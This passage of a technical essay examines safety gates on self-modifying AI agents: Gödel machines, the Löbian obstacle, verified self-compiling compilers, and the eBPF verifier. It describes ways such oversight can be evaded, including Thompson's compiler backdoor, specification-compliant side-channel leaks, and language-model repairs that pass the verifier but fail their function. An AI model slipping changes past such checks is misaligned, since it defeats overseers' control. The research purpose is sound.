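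This is consistent with the earlier finding that inserting a check makes the boot-sector policy provable for every safe program. Precision in this sense requires the best possible answer to every question the analysis can express, including whether the program ever reaches its end. A gate needs an answer to only one question, and an inserted check can supply it. In *Local Completeness in Abstract Interpretation*, Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues call precision for all programs and inputs very rare, and relax the requirement to particular inputs.

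These results mean that a verifier often returns "unknown" on a self-modifying agent's patch because of how the patch is written rather than the idea behind it. The rate of "unknown" verdicts therefore depends on both the proposer and the verifier, and would change if a different proposer submitted the same ideas.

### Better search within the same limits

A proposer that learned which forms pass would waste fewer submissions. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes this from an increase in what the gate can accept. Which tasks have an acceptable solution depends on the verifier and on the changes the agent is allowed to make. The agent's search affects how soon it finds those solutions.

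Lu tested the distinction on small programs that take eight true-or-false inputs and combine them through a fixed tree of seven operators. Every operator starts as AND, and the agent may change any operator to OR or to XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. This allows 3⁷ = 2,187 programs, each computing a different function. Lu used each function in turn as the target. The verifier compared every candidate with the target on all 256 possible inputs, and either accepted the candidate or returned the first input on which the two differed.

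A blind search procedure tried the candidates in order. A guided procedure used the same order but skipped any candidate that failed on an input the verifier had already returned. Over all 2,187 targets and 16 different orders, the blind procedure needed 1,094 verifier calls on average, while the guided procedure needed 10.42 and never more than 35. Both always found the same solution. Lu cautions that these figures overstate the reduction in computation, because the guided procedure still has to test the skipped candidates against its stored inputs.

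The guided search therefore made no new targets reachable. The same gate rejected 99.9 percent of the blind procedure's submissions and 90.4 percent of the guided procedure's, so the lower rejection rate does not mean that the gate was more permissive.

Lu then compared two sets of permissions. If the agent may change only the four operators next to the inputs, it can reach 81 targets. It cannot reach the function that is true when the first four inputs are all true or the last four are all true. When the first four inputs are true and the last four are false, this target is true. But AND, OR and XOR all give false when both of their inputs are false, so the half of the tree that reads the last four inputs gives false. The top operator is still AND, so the whole program gives false too. No search procedure can therefore reach the target under these permissions. Permission to change the top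 operator to OR makes it reachable.

More generally, Lu proves that a new version of an agent can solve a task beyond the old version's reach only if its gate admits records that the old gate excluded, or accepts a solution based on a record that was insufficient for the old gate. Lu calls this elementary, and it follows almost directly from the definitions. If a gate blocks a useful ability altogether, a better proposer will not recover it. Someone must strengthen the verifier, let it consider new kinds of evidence, or widen the agent's permissions.

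Lu's experiment used no language model, and its verifier could check every input, so it never had to return "unknown". But the distinction depends only on which solutions a gate accepts, so it applies to conservative gates too. It also suggests counting tasks instead of patches. A gate that relies on interval analysis refuses variant C of the bounds check but loses no ability, because variant A displays the same lines.

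### Run-time checks and their price

When no provable version is available, the gate or the proposer can often make one by inserting run-time checks, as with the boot-sector policy. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out exactly which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program's execution. Basin et al. (2012) summarize the answer as two conditions. The sequence of actions in a single run must be enough to determine whether that run obeyed the policy, and a run that obeys the policy must have obeyed it at every earlier point.

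The boot-sector rule meets both conditions. A requirement that the program eventually halt fails the second, because it is unmet until the program stops. A designer can replace it with a time limit, such as an hour, which a monitor can enforce, but this changes the program's behavior whenever the job takes longer than the limit.

When a monitor can enforce a policy by checking each dangerous operation before it runs, the checks add at most a fixed length to the program per operation. Any short safe program therefore has a provably safe counterpart of similar length, and the huge differences in length that Blum's theorem predicts do not arise. The theorem does apply to gates that require proof of halting, because a check cannot guarantee halting without imposing a time limit.

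The checks take time, especially inside a loop that does little else. Static analysis can reduce that time by showing which checks are unnecessary. Of the two safe variants of the bounds check, only C would need an extra comparison.

Variant B, which makes an illegal read on every request, shows the other drawback. A check that stops the program before that read makes it provably safe but useless. A less obvious mistake might stop it once in a thousand requests, perhaps in the middle of a long task. A gate that adds checks automatically therefore moves some of the loss from adoption to use, where the rate of "unknown" verdicts does not measure it. The agent's designer would also need to count halted runs, or use a benchmark that includes them.

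*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* describes monitors that can stop a program, suppress a dangerous action, or insert an action on the program's behalf. For the line-viewing tool, a monitor could replace an illegal position with the last legal one and let the tool continue, but the agent may then receive text it did not request. Similarly, suppressing a write may leave the program running as if it had updated the file.

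### How much capability an unknown rate represents

Even a perfectly measured missed-safe rate does not determine how much capability is lost, because improvements differ in value. As an illustration with invented assumptions, suppose every candidate is safe and improves the agent by some amount *g*, which follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so small improvements are common and large ones rare. The chance that the verifier can prove an improvement safe is e^(−*kg*), which falls more steeply with *g* when *k* is larger. Large gains might be harder to prove safe because they tend to come from larger or more unusual changes to the code.

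The share of improvements that pass the gate is the average chance of proof:

∫₀^∞ e^(−*g*) e^(−*kg*) d*g* = 1/(1 + *k*)

To find the share of the total gain, weight each improvement by its size:

∫₀^∞ *g* e^(−*g*) e^(−*kg*) d*g* = 1/(1 + *k*)²

The square appears because the gate admits fewer improvements, and those it admits are smaller on average. At *k* = 0.25 it keeps 80 percent of the improvements but only 64 percent of the gain. At *k* = 1 it keeps half of the improvements and a quarter of the gain.

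Other assumptions about the chance of proof give the same missed-safe rate of 50 percent with a very different loss:

| Chance of proving an improvement of size *g* | Improvements kept | Total gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| e^(−*g*): large gains are harder to prove | 50% | 25% |
| 1/2 for every improvement | 50% | 50% |
| 1 − e^(−*g*): large gains are easier to prove | 50% | 75% |

The last case could happen. A one-line change to a setting might help an agent greatly and be easy to prove safe, while the verifier might fail to reach a verdict on a large rewrite that only tidies the code.

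The proposer can recover some of the lost gain by rewriting undecided patches. Suppose *k* = 1 and the proposer writes each improvement in up to three different ways, stopping when one passes. If each version has the same independent chance of proof, the gate keeps 75 percent of the improvements and about 48 percent of the gain, nearly twice the share of gain it keeps without rewrites. The unknown rate in the gate's log still rises from 50 to about 59 percent, because the proposer keeps resubmitting the improvements that are hardest to prove. Real rewrites would probably help less, since several versions of one idea are likely to fail for the same reason.

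So the rate of "unknown" verdicts alone does not determine how much capability the agent loses to the gate, and the rate can rise while the loss falls. To estimate the loss, an experimenter would have to sample the patches that received "unknown", establish which meet the specification, and run those in isolation to measure how much each would improve the agent. The sample would have to be large if a few rare patches supply most of the gain. The experimenter would also have to find out whether the proposer could achieve the same improvement in a provable form, and how much speed would be lost and how many runs would halt as a result.

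Adding up each patch's separate gain still leaves out how one patch affects the next. A refused patch may have been a necessary step towards several later ones, or a later patch may have made it redundant. To capture these effects, an experimenter could run the same agent with and without the gate, give both runs the same computing budget, and compare their abilities at the end. Some of the ungated agent's lead may come from unsafe patches, so the experimenter would also have to check which of its changes break the specification.

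## Systems that replace themselves by proof

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Before it changes itself, the Gödel machine must take into account how the rewrite would affect later rewrites.

### The Gödel machine

The machine runs two programs side by side. A problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. A proof searcher looks for useful rewrites. It starts from axioms that describe the hardware (how each instruction changes the memory), the machine's initial code, the costs and rewards, the designer's assumptions about the environment, and a utility function, which assigns a value to the machine's future. It also uses the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability. The machine can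 contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs can print their own text.

The searcher tries out short programs that build proofs. Such a program can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording what some part of the memory contains at a stated time, so it cannot insert an invalid step. It also writes a candidate program, `switchprog`, that would carry out the rewrite. The machine runs `switchprog` once a proof ends in a *target theorem*:

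*u*(state at time *t*, switch on) > *u*(state at time *t*, switch off)

Here *u* is the utility function, and *t* is slightly in the future because checking takes time. If the switch is on, `switchprog` takes over at time *t*; otherwise the present code keeps running.

If the present code keeps running, it also keeps searching and may find other rewrites, so the right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of everything the machine would gain by waiting. If a much better rewrite were due tomorrow and the present one would prevent it, the inequality would be false. Schmidhuber calls a rewrite that passes this test "globally optimal", meaning that switching now is better than waiting, given the utility function, the axioms and the current searcher, not that the new program is the best possible one.

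Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the argument also requires them to be true. A consistent system can still prove false statements, for instance if one of its axioms misdescribes the hardware, so the axioms belong to the trusted base.

Some target theorems should be easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. The time saved over the machine's life far exceeds the time needed to install the change, so the machine does not have to calculate the exact utility of making the change or of not making it. The machine may replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the new one is better according to the current one.

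No full implementation of the Gödel machine has made a useful improvement to itself. Bas Steunebrink, who was building one in Schmidhuber's group, described its state in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. He had written a programming system in which running code has about 50 million opportunities per second to inspect and alter itself on a desktop computer. He was still encoding the system's own rules of operation in a form it could reason about, and it was unclear how well automatic provers would handle statements about running code that contained the prover. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) counts the Gödel machine among several self-referential designs that were neither practical nor meant to be.

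One reason is the time the search takes. The searcher divides its time among proof-building programs in proportion to a prior probability. In the simplest version, a language with *K* instructions gives a program of length *n* the probability *K*^(−*n*). With ten instructions, a program of length 20 gets one step in every 10²⁰, which is about one step every 3,000 years on a computer that executes a billion steps per second. Schmidhuber proves that the search time grows at the best possible rate as problems get harder, but this guarantee ignores constant factors, however large. A better guess about where to look would shrink the factor. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, points out that language models can now propose modifications together with their proofs.

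To prove that a rewrite raises utility, a system needs axioms that describe its environment precisely enough for that conclusion to follow. The designer must supply these axioms, even if the system gets better at searching for proofs. Such a description is hard to write for a present-day agent, as Zhang and colleagues' extra testing tool showed. Löb's theorem creates a further difficulty for any agent whose successor will also act on proofs.

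### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and write □φ for the statement "T proves φ". In 1955 Martin Löb proved that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. In other words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T can prove φ itself.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Gödel's methods make it possible to construct such a sentence within arithmetic.

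1. Suppose T proves ψ. Then T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ". T also proves that it proves ψ, because checking a proof is a finite calculation. So T proves φ.
2. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Together with step 2, this gives □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ.
5. T therefore proves □ψ, and by step 3 it proves φ.

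If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ is equivalent to the claim that T is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### The obstacle to approving a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 how this affects self-modifying agents, and named the problem the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derive it for a simple agent that has a default action and an untrusted component called the suggester. The suggester may offer a different action with a proof in T that the new action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise.

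Suppose the suggested action is to install a successor with the same design but a better suggester. The obvious argument in its favor goes like this:

- The successor will take either its own default action or an action that T has proved to be at least as good.
- Whatever T proves is true.
- The successor will therefore do at least as well as its default, which is no worse than the old agent's default.

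The agent has to prove all this in T. The middle step requires T to prove □φ → φ for every possible action, where φ states that the action is at least as good as the default. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove φ for every action, so the agent would approve any action, however destructive. Without the middle step, the argument fails and the agent rejects a successor that its designers can see is safe.

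The agent needs the argument because it can't work out exactly what a smarter successor would do in every situation. If it could, it would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls this the Vingean principle, and uses the term Vingean reflection for the more abstract reasoning that the agent needs instead. Researchers call the topic "tiling" because they want each agent to approve a successor that shares its important properties, like identical tiles laid in a row.

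Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the obstacle also applies to Gödel machines. A Gödel machine cannot prove that its own proof system is consistent, so it cannot rule out that its present code will later exploit a contradiction and adopt the best possible policy by accident. They argue that it can therefore never prove any action strictly better than continuing to run that code. This conclusion is too strong, because it fails for another of Schmidhuber's examples, in which the machine is in the middle of a long set-up phase although it would earn the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. No later discovery could make up for the reward lost by waiting, so the proof that it should start pressing does not depend on the proof system's consistency. The obstacle arises when the value of a rewrite depends on what the machine will prove later, as it does for most rewrites that keep the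 machine improving.

Giving the agent the missing axiom leads to what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's goal is to get a button pressed, no matter when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice a moment later with the same code. If it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed eventually. An agent that trusts such proofs concludes each time that waiting is fine, so it never presses the button. An agent that uses ordinary set theory cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button at once. Any remedy for the obstacle has to avoid this paradox.

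### Partial escapes

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss a chain of formal systems. T₀ is ordinary set theory, and each Tₙ₊₁ adds to Tₙ the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a successor that reasons in T₆. After seven such rewrites, the agent reasons in T₀ and cannot approve another successor this way. Each successor can also prove less than the one before.

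Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of systems in which each can trust the next, so there is no limit to the number of rewrites. The systems prove only true statements, but the trust covers only statements of the form "for every time *l*, this condition holds up to *l*", where a program can check each case. Fallenstein and Soares use the example condition "the AI does not destroy the world". They also show how to write a comparison of total rewards in this form, provided that later rewards count for less and everything in the sum is computable.

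The restriction matters little for a fixed safety property. "The program never writes to the boot sector" has the required form, as do many other rules that a run-time monitor could enforce, but "The button will eventually be pressed" does not.

Other researchers have changed the kind of reasoning the agent uses. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if they can express sentences like ψ, and offers two replacements that avoid the problem. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), existing results on Vingean reflection covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that settle for any outcome above a threshold. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, building on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not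 apply to probabilistic reasoning. But Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system runs into almost the same procrastination paradox. A gate that accepted a patch because it was very probably safe would also no longer be sound.

### A gate with a fixed checker

The obstacle does not affect a gate whose proof checker stays outside the agent and never changes. The designers have to trust the checker's logic, but the agent never has to prove that this trust is justified.

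Whether the Löbian obstacle arises depends on how the designers write the specification. If it requires that a version *and all its descendants* never write to the boot sector, the proof for each version must cover programs that nobody has written yet. The only general argument would be that the gate will reject unsafe descendants because whatever it proves is true, and relying on that claim brings back the obstacle. The designers can avoid this by requiring only that each version behave safely itself and never run new code without sending it through the gate. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) also mentions the option of restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite.

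Amin has built a small system of this kind and describes it using the same words, "gate" and "proposer". The system is a tower of interpreters. Each level runs the programs on the level below, and a program can change the rules by which the level above runs it. A change takes effect only if it comes with a proof, checked by Lean, that it is a conservative extension, meaning that programs that already worked still give the same results. One accepted change makes the expression `(2 3 4)`, which previously had no meaning, multiply the three numbers and return 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still returns 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

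This requirement is less restrictive than requiring unchanged behavior, because it allows new functions. It would permit adding a line-viewing command, as long as the old commands still worked as before. However, it does not limit what the new command does, so a gate would still need a separate safety property.

In Amin's system, a gate's policy can also change, but only if the gate one level up approves the change. The Lean proof checker stays fixed.

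### Provers that replace their own checkers

The theorem prover Milawa lets users replace its proof checker. Jared Davis built it for his doctoral dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin in 2009. Its kernel, about 2,000 lines of Lisp, starts with a checker that accepts only very small logical steps, so proofs of anything substantial are enormous. A user can write a new checker that accepts larger steps, then use the current checker to prove that every formula the new one accepts also has a proof made of the original small steps. The kernel then switches to the new checker. This approach is called reflection. According to *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, it differs from other ways of extending a prover in that the existing prover carries out the proof about the extension.

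Milawa avoids the Löbian obstacle because the required theorem concerns provability instead of truth. The theorem states that if the new checker accepts φ, then the original system proves φ. It does not state that φ is true, so the system never has to prove its own soundness.

Davis went through eleven levels of checkers this way. The second level could take steps of propositional logic, and the highest levels added automatic rewriting and induction. The higher levels made proofs shorter but did not make new theorems provable. A gate that upgraded its checker this way would run out of time or memory less often, and so return fewer "unknown" verdicts, but it still could not accept a patch whose safety the original logic cannot prove.

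Magnus Myreen and Davis later used a different prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that its kernel follows that logic. They also built a Lisp system of about 7,500 lines of machine code, proved it correct, and ran Milawa on it to process a four-gigabyte proof file. Their final theorem, published in 2014, covers everything down to the machine code and guarantees that Milawa prints only true statements. This does not contradict Gödel, because HOL4 uses a stronger logic. The guarantee now depends on trusting HOL4, its logic and the model of the processor instead of Milawa.

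The case is different when a checker adds new axioms and can therefore prove more. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, worked out what an agent has to assume to conclude that a provable statement is true. They placed a copy of higher-order logic (HOL), the logic that HOL4 uses, inside HOL4 itself. Their software then derives φ in the outer logic from a proof of φ in the inner one. It relies on a theorem that whatever the inner logic proves is true in every model of that logic, and it constructs a model whose objects match those of the outer logic.

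The argument requires an extra axiom stating that a very large infinite set exists. The inner logic does not have this axiom, so it cannot repeat the argument for a third logic inside it. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume an infinite hierarchy of such sets for an agent that replaces itself repeatedly. They based this extension on model polymorphism, an earlier technique for verifying systems that replace themselves.

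The software requires a lot of bookkeeping. For an expression as short as `Suc x`, the number after *x*, it first produces an equation with seven assumptions about types, constants and variables. Later stages prove most of these assumptions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the way HOL handles general types caused difficulties that the earlier theory had not revealed. The project built on existing formal proofs of HOL's soundness, but did not replace a running agent or make anything faster. The next step would have been toy agents inside HOL.

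### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can execute. Most compilers for general-purpose languages can compile their own source code, and this creates a security problem that Ken Thompson described in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. An attacker changes a compiler's source so that the compiler inserts a back door whenever it compiles a certain program S. A second change makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a compiler. The attacker compiles this version, installs it and restores the original source. Every later compiler built with the installed one contains both changes, although they no longer appear in any source code. A gate that examined only source code would therefore approve both S and the compilers.

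CakeML, a compiler for a dialect of the programming language ML, has been proved correct down to the machine code. In 2014, after several years of work, Ramana Kumar, Myreen, Michael Norrish and Scott Owens presented a version that compiles itself. They wrote the compiler as a mathematical function in HOL4 and proved that its output behaves like its input. A tool from *Proof-Producing Synthesis of ML from HOL* (Myreen and Owens, 2012) turned this function into an ML program and proved that the two correspond. HOL4 then evaluated the compiler function on that program, step by step within the logic, which produced machine code and a proof that this code is a correct compiler.

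CakeML's self-compilation replaced a function that only the HOL4 theorem prover could evaluate, very slowly, with an ordinary program. No other compiler takes part in the translation, so none can insert a back door directly. But HOL4 runs on software that another compiler produced, and a sufficiently elaborate version of Thompson's attack could target that software. Self-compilation removed components from the trusted base, but the compiler did not design a better version of itself.

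### Chlipala's self-improving compiler

Adam Chlipala's 2026 proposal, *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, would add the missing improvement. Its safety argument is an induction. It starts with a compiler and a machine-checked proof that the compiler's output always behaves like its input. When this compiler translates the source code of a correct compiler, the result behaves like that source code and is therefore also a correct compiler. The same holds for every later generation. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle, because the argument is about what programs do and never requires a logic to prove its own soundness.

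The induction does not guarantee that the generations get better. Suppose the source code S never changes and the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. The initial compiler translates S into C₁, C₁ translates S into C₂, and C₂ translates S into C₃. C₁ and C₂ both behave as S prescribes, so they produce the same output from S. C₂ and C₃ are therefore identical, and no later generation improves on C₂.

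For the process to continue, someone must either change the source code and prove the new version correct, or write source code that leaves some choices open. Chlipala wants the compiler to search through many equivalent programs in parallel, as engineers now do by hand when they optimize AI software. A faster compiler could then examine more alternatives in the same time, and might find a faster successor. CakeML does not do this kind of search. CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, cannot compile itself, because it translates C but is written in the language of the Rocq proof assistant.

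Leaving choices open in a specification makes improvement possible, but it can also let a system leak secrets. Chlipala gives the example of an email server that is allowed to list an employee's messages in any order. The server could choose an order that depends on the contents of the boss's inbox, which would leak information about that inbox while still meeting the specification. Similarly, a compiler that serves several customers could reveal one customer's source code through the way it optimizes another's.

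Even if the order of the messages were fixed, the server's response time might depend on the boss's inbox. And even if the total time stayed the same, a program sharing the server's memory might learn something from the timing of each write. A proof about inputs and outputs does not cover these indirect leaks, which are called side channels.

Chlipala suggests defining a set of safe, fixed behaviors and letting the system choose one of them. In an earlier project, Chlipala and colleagues proved that a compiler introduces no timing leaks by requiring each compiler run to settle on one deterministic behavior that depends only on non-secret data. For the email server, this approach would allow any message-ordering rule that ignores other people's inboxes. It works for leaks that the designers have thought of and included in their model of the machine, but someone still has to decide which behaviors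 belong in the set.

A compiler is unusually well suited to verified self-improvement because its specification, that output programs behave like their sources, is precise and stays the same across generations. The economic value could also be large, since AI systems run on compiled code and faster code needs less hardware. But most changes an agent might want to make to itself, such as the line-viewing tool, are meant to alter its behavior and have no such specification.

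Faster code lets an agent try more ideas with the same computing budget, but the share of the agent's work that the compiler can speed up limits the benefit. If code that the compiler can improve accounts for 80 percent of an agent's running time, doubling that code's speed reduces the total to 60 percent of the original. No further improvement to that code could bring the total below 20 percent.

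## Static analyzers in daily use as gates

Since 2014 the Linux kernel has let users load small programs into it while it runs. A static analyzer, the eBPF verifier, first checks each program, and the kernel rejects any that the verifier cannot prove safe. Airbus has used another analyzer, Astrée, to check flight-control software. Both tools use abstract interpretation, the general method behind interval analysis, and neither requires the programmer to write a proof.

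### How abstract interpretation loses precision

Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the theory of abstract interpretation in 1977. An analyzer based on it runs a program on descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. Its *abstract domain* is the set of descriptions it can use. In interval analysis the descriptions are ranges, so a variable that is always 4 or 6 gets the range 4 to 6, which also contains 5. Another domain records each binary digit as 0, 1 or unknown (x). It describes 4 and 6 exactly, as 01x0, but its best description of "3 or 4" is 0xxx, which covers everything from 0 to 7.

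For each instruction, the analyzer has a *transfer function*, which takes a description of the values before the instruction and returns one that covers every possible value afterwards. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Precision of Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier*, show how easily a designer can get one wrong. Their example is the AND instruction, which keeps the binary digits that are 1 in both inputs. Suppose one input lies between 142 and 145 and the other between 13 and 15. Applying AND to the ends of the two ranges, in all four combinations, gives results from 1 to 14, but the possible results are 0, 1, 12, 13, 14 and 15. A transfer function that returned 1 to 14 would be unsound because it would leave out 0 and 15. The smallest sound range, 0 to 15, includes ten values that never occur.

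Where two paths through a program meet, most analyzers *join* the two descriptions into one that covers both:

```
if sensor_ok:  x = 1
else:          x = -1
y = 10 / x
```

The analyzer has an exact value for `x` on each path. When the paths join, it merges these values into the smallest range that covers both −1 and 1. That range contains 0, so the analyzer cannot rule out a division by zero.

Loops cause a further loss:

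```
i = 0
n = 0
while i < 100:
    if button_pressed():  n = n + 1
    i = i + 1
```

If the analyzer followed this loop round by round, it would find that `i` is 0, then 0 to 1, then 0 to 2, and so on. On a loop with no fixed limit, it might never finish. *Widening* makes the analysis finish by replacing an upper bound with infinity when it grows from one round to the next. The analyzer then checks that the new description covers all further rounds. It can then recover some precision from the loop's condition, which keeps `i` from exceeding 100. But the condition does not mention `n`, so the range of `n` stays at 0 to infinity, even though `n` can never be larger than `i`.

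Analyzing the two paths separately would avoid the false alarm about division, and a relational domain could link `n` to `i`, but both take more computation.

### Astrée and flight-control code

Astrée checks C programs for run-time errors, such as division by zero, arithmetic overflow and reads outside an array. Patrick Cousot's group in Paris designed it for one family of programs, the control software of Airbus aircraft. These programs do not use recursion or request extra memory while running, and they do most of their work in a single outer loop that repeats at a fixed rate throughout the flight.

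In 2003 Bruno Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues reported that refining an analyzer cut its false alarms on a 132,000-line program from 1,200 to 11, or to 3 on some versions of the program. In November of that year, Astrée analyzed the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 in 80 minutes and raised no alarms, which proved that the software had none of the errors Astrée looks for.

The designers achieved this by studying the false alarms and adding domains to deal with their causes. One domain relates counters like `n` to the number of rounds the outer loop has completed. The maximum length of a flight limits that number. Another handles digital filters, which smooth a sensor's readings by computing each output from recent readings and the filter's last two outputs. Ranges allow both earlier outputs to take their worst values together, so the computed bound can grow on every round.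 The designers therefore added a domain of ellipses, because each pair of successive outputs stays inside an ellipse.

Most of this progress would not have changed a gate's verdict, because a gate judges the whole program, and a program with 11 unresolved alarms is as unproved as one with 1,200. The verdict changes only when the count reaches zero. The designers of a self-modifying agent could tune an analyzer in the same way, since successive versions of one agent are likely to resemble each other. But the agent might propose a kind of code that they had not tuned the analyzer for, and its useful patches would then have to wait until someone added a domain to the analyzer.

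### The eBPF verifier

eBPF programs run inside the Linux kernel, where they filter network traffic, measure performance or enforce security rules. A mistake there can crash the machine or expose all of its memory. Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues (2024), in *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*, list what the verifier requires. Among other things, a program may access only the memory it has permission to use, must release every lock it takes, must not leak kernel data to users, and must terminate.

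This verifier is the closest working analogue of a conservative gate on self-modification. It checks each program automatically before the program runs, and rejects any that it cannot prove safe. It has no separate verdict for "unknown", so the programmer gets the same refusal whether the program is unsafe or the verifier could not prove it safe.

An eBPF program computes with eleven 64-bit registers. The verifier records whether each register holds a number or a pointer (a memory address). For a pointer, it also records the kind of object the pointer refers to and how far into that object it points. Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte (2026) explain in *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* that the verifier describes each number with five domains. One records the binary digits, and the other four record ranges, because the same bits represent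 different numbers depending on whether the program treats them as signed and whether it uses all 64 bits or only the lower 32.

The domains exchange information but lose some of it. Suppose a register's range is 10 to 14 and its binary digits are 1x0x, where x is unknown, which allows 8, 9, 12 and 13. Only 12 and 13 fit both descriptions. The verifier compares little more than the smallest and largest values each description allows, so it lowers the upper limit to 13 but leaves the lower limit at 10.

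Most analyzers join paths, but the verifier copies its records at each branch it cannot predict and follows each path separately. In the division example, it would therefore establish that `x` is never 0. It also follows most loops round by round instead of widening. The drawback is that twenty unpredictable branches in a row can produce more than a million paths. To save work, the verifier stores its records at certain points in the program. It stops following a path that reaches one of these points with records already covered by an earlier, successful check. This shortcut often fails for branches inside a loop, because each round leaves different values that matter later.

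The verifier gives up and refuses a program once it has examined a total of a million instructions across all paths. Wu, Feng and colleagues report in *VEP* that the limit was 4,096 instructions before kernel version 5.2.

In some cases the kernel's developers have replaced analysis with a prohibition. Two programs can block each other forever if each holds a lock that the other needs. The verifier prevents this by letting a program hold only one lock at a time, which also excludes programs that could safely hold two. In other cases the kernel relies on a run-time check. It lets programs read through certain untrusted pointers and supplies zeros instead of crashing if a read fails.

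### Safe programs that the verifier refuses

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program stores two records, one after the other, in an 800-byte buffer. The first has a length *u* between 0 and 800, and the second may use the remaining 800 − *u* bytes. The verifier gives both *u* and 800 − *u* the range 0 to 800, so it calculates that the second record might end at byte 1,600. Variant C of the bounds check failed for the same reason.

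Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, searched the change histories of three eBPF projects, Cilium, Aya and Katran, to find out what programmers do after such refusals. They found 72 changes programmers had made to get a program past the verifier, and confirmed that the original program was safe in every case.

| Workaround | Number |
|---|---|
| Splitting or simplifying a program that exceeded a limit | 27 |
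| Steering the compiler towards code the verifier accepts | 22 |
| Changing the source code to help the verifier | 15 |
| Avoiding a bug in the verifier | 9 |
| Rewriting a standard function | 1 |

The numbers add up to 74, probably because Jia and colleagues also discuss two problems from other projects. One of these projects, BMC, speeds up a data store by answering some requests inside the kernel. Its design needs only two eBPF programs, one for incoming and one for outgoing traffic, but its developers had to split them into seven. Passing data between the programs takes time, and the developers also had to restrict the size of the data BMC handles. Linux has since raised the limit that forced them to do this.

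The second group of workarounds shows that the compiler can determine the verdict. In one case from Cilium, the kernel declares a field as a 32-bit number, although it stands for a pointer, so the compiler copied it with a 32-bit instruction. The verifier treated the copy as an ordinary number and rejected the program's use of it as an address. The programmers wrote that step in assembly language so that the compiler would not change it. Theory predicts that equivalent programs can get different verdicts, and in this case the compiler determined which version the verifier received.

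In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected 936 candidate cases of rejection from programmers' forums, code repositories and the kernel's own tests, and rebuilt them with one recent kernel and compiler. The verifier rejected 235 of the rebuilt programs. In 191 cases the fix changed the program's source code, and they classify these as program bugs, such as a missing check on an array index. In the other 44 cases (19 percent), the source code was correct and the fix belonged in the compiler (18 cases), the environment (14) or the verifier (12).

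The 19 percent figure may underestimate the share of refusals that involved safe programs. Many of the workarounds that Jia and colleagues counted changed the source code of a safe program, and a rule that classifies cases by where the fix was made would count those cases as program bugs.

Zheng and colleagues also asked language models to repair programs the verifier had refused, as a proposer would have to do when its patch comes back as "unknown". They set 75 tasks and counted a repair as successful only if the verifier accepted the program and it still did its job. GLM 5.2 succeeded at the first attempt on 28 tasks when given the verifier's error log, and on 38 when given a diagnosis of where the verifier had lost the fact it needed. Qwen3.6 27B, a smaller model, improved from 22 to 38. Stronger models would probably repair more programs.

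With the original log, 64 of GLM 5.2's 75 programs passed the verifier, but 36 of those 64 failed a test of what the program did. If an agent repaired its own patches this way, many would pass a safety gate without doing their job, and only a benchmark would catch them.

Both studies can include only cases that left a trace, such as a code change or a forum question. They miss programmers who gave up on a program, or never started one because they expected a refusal. The 72 changes show that workarounds exist and take effort, but not how often programmers fail to find one. A gate on self-modification could provide better data, because it could log every patch the proposer submits and later abandons.

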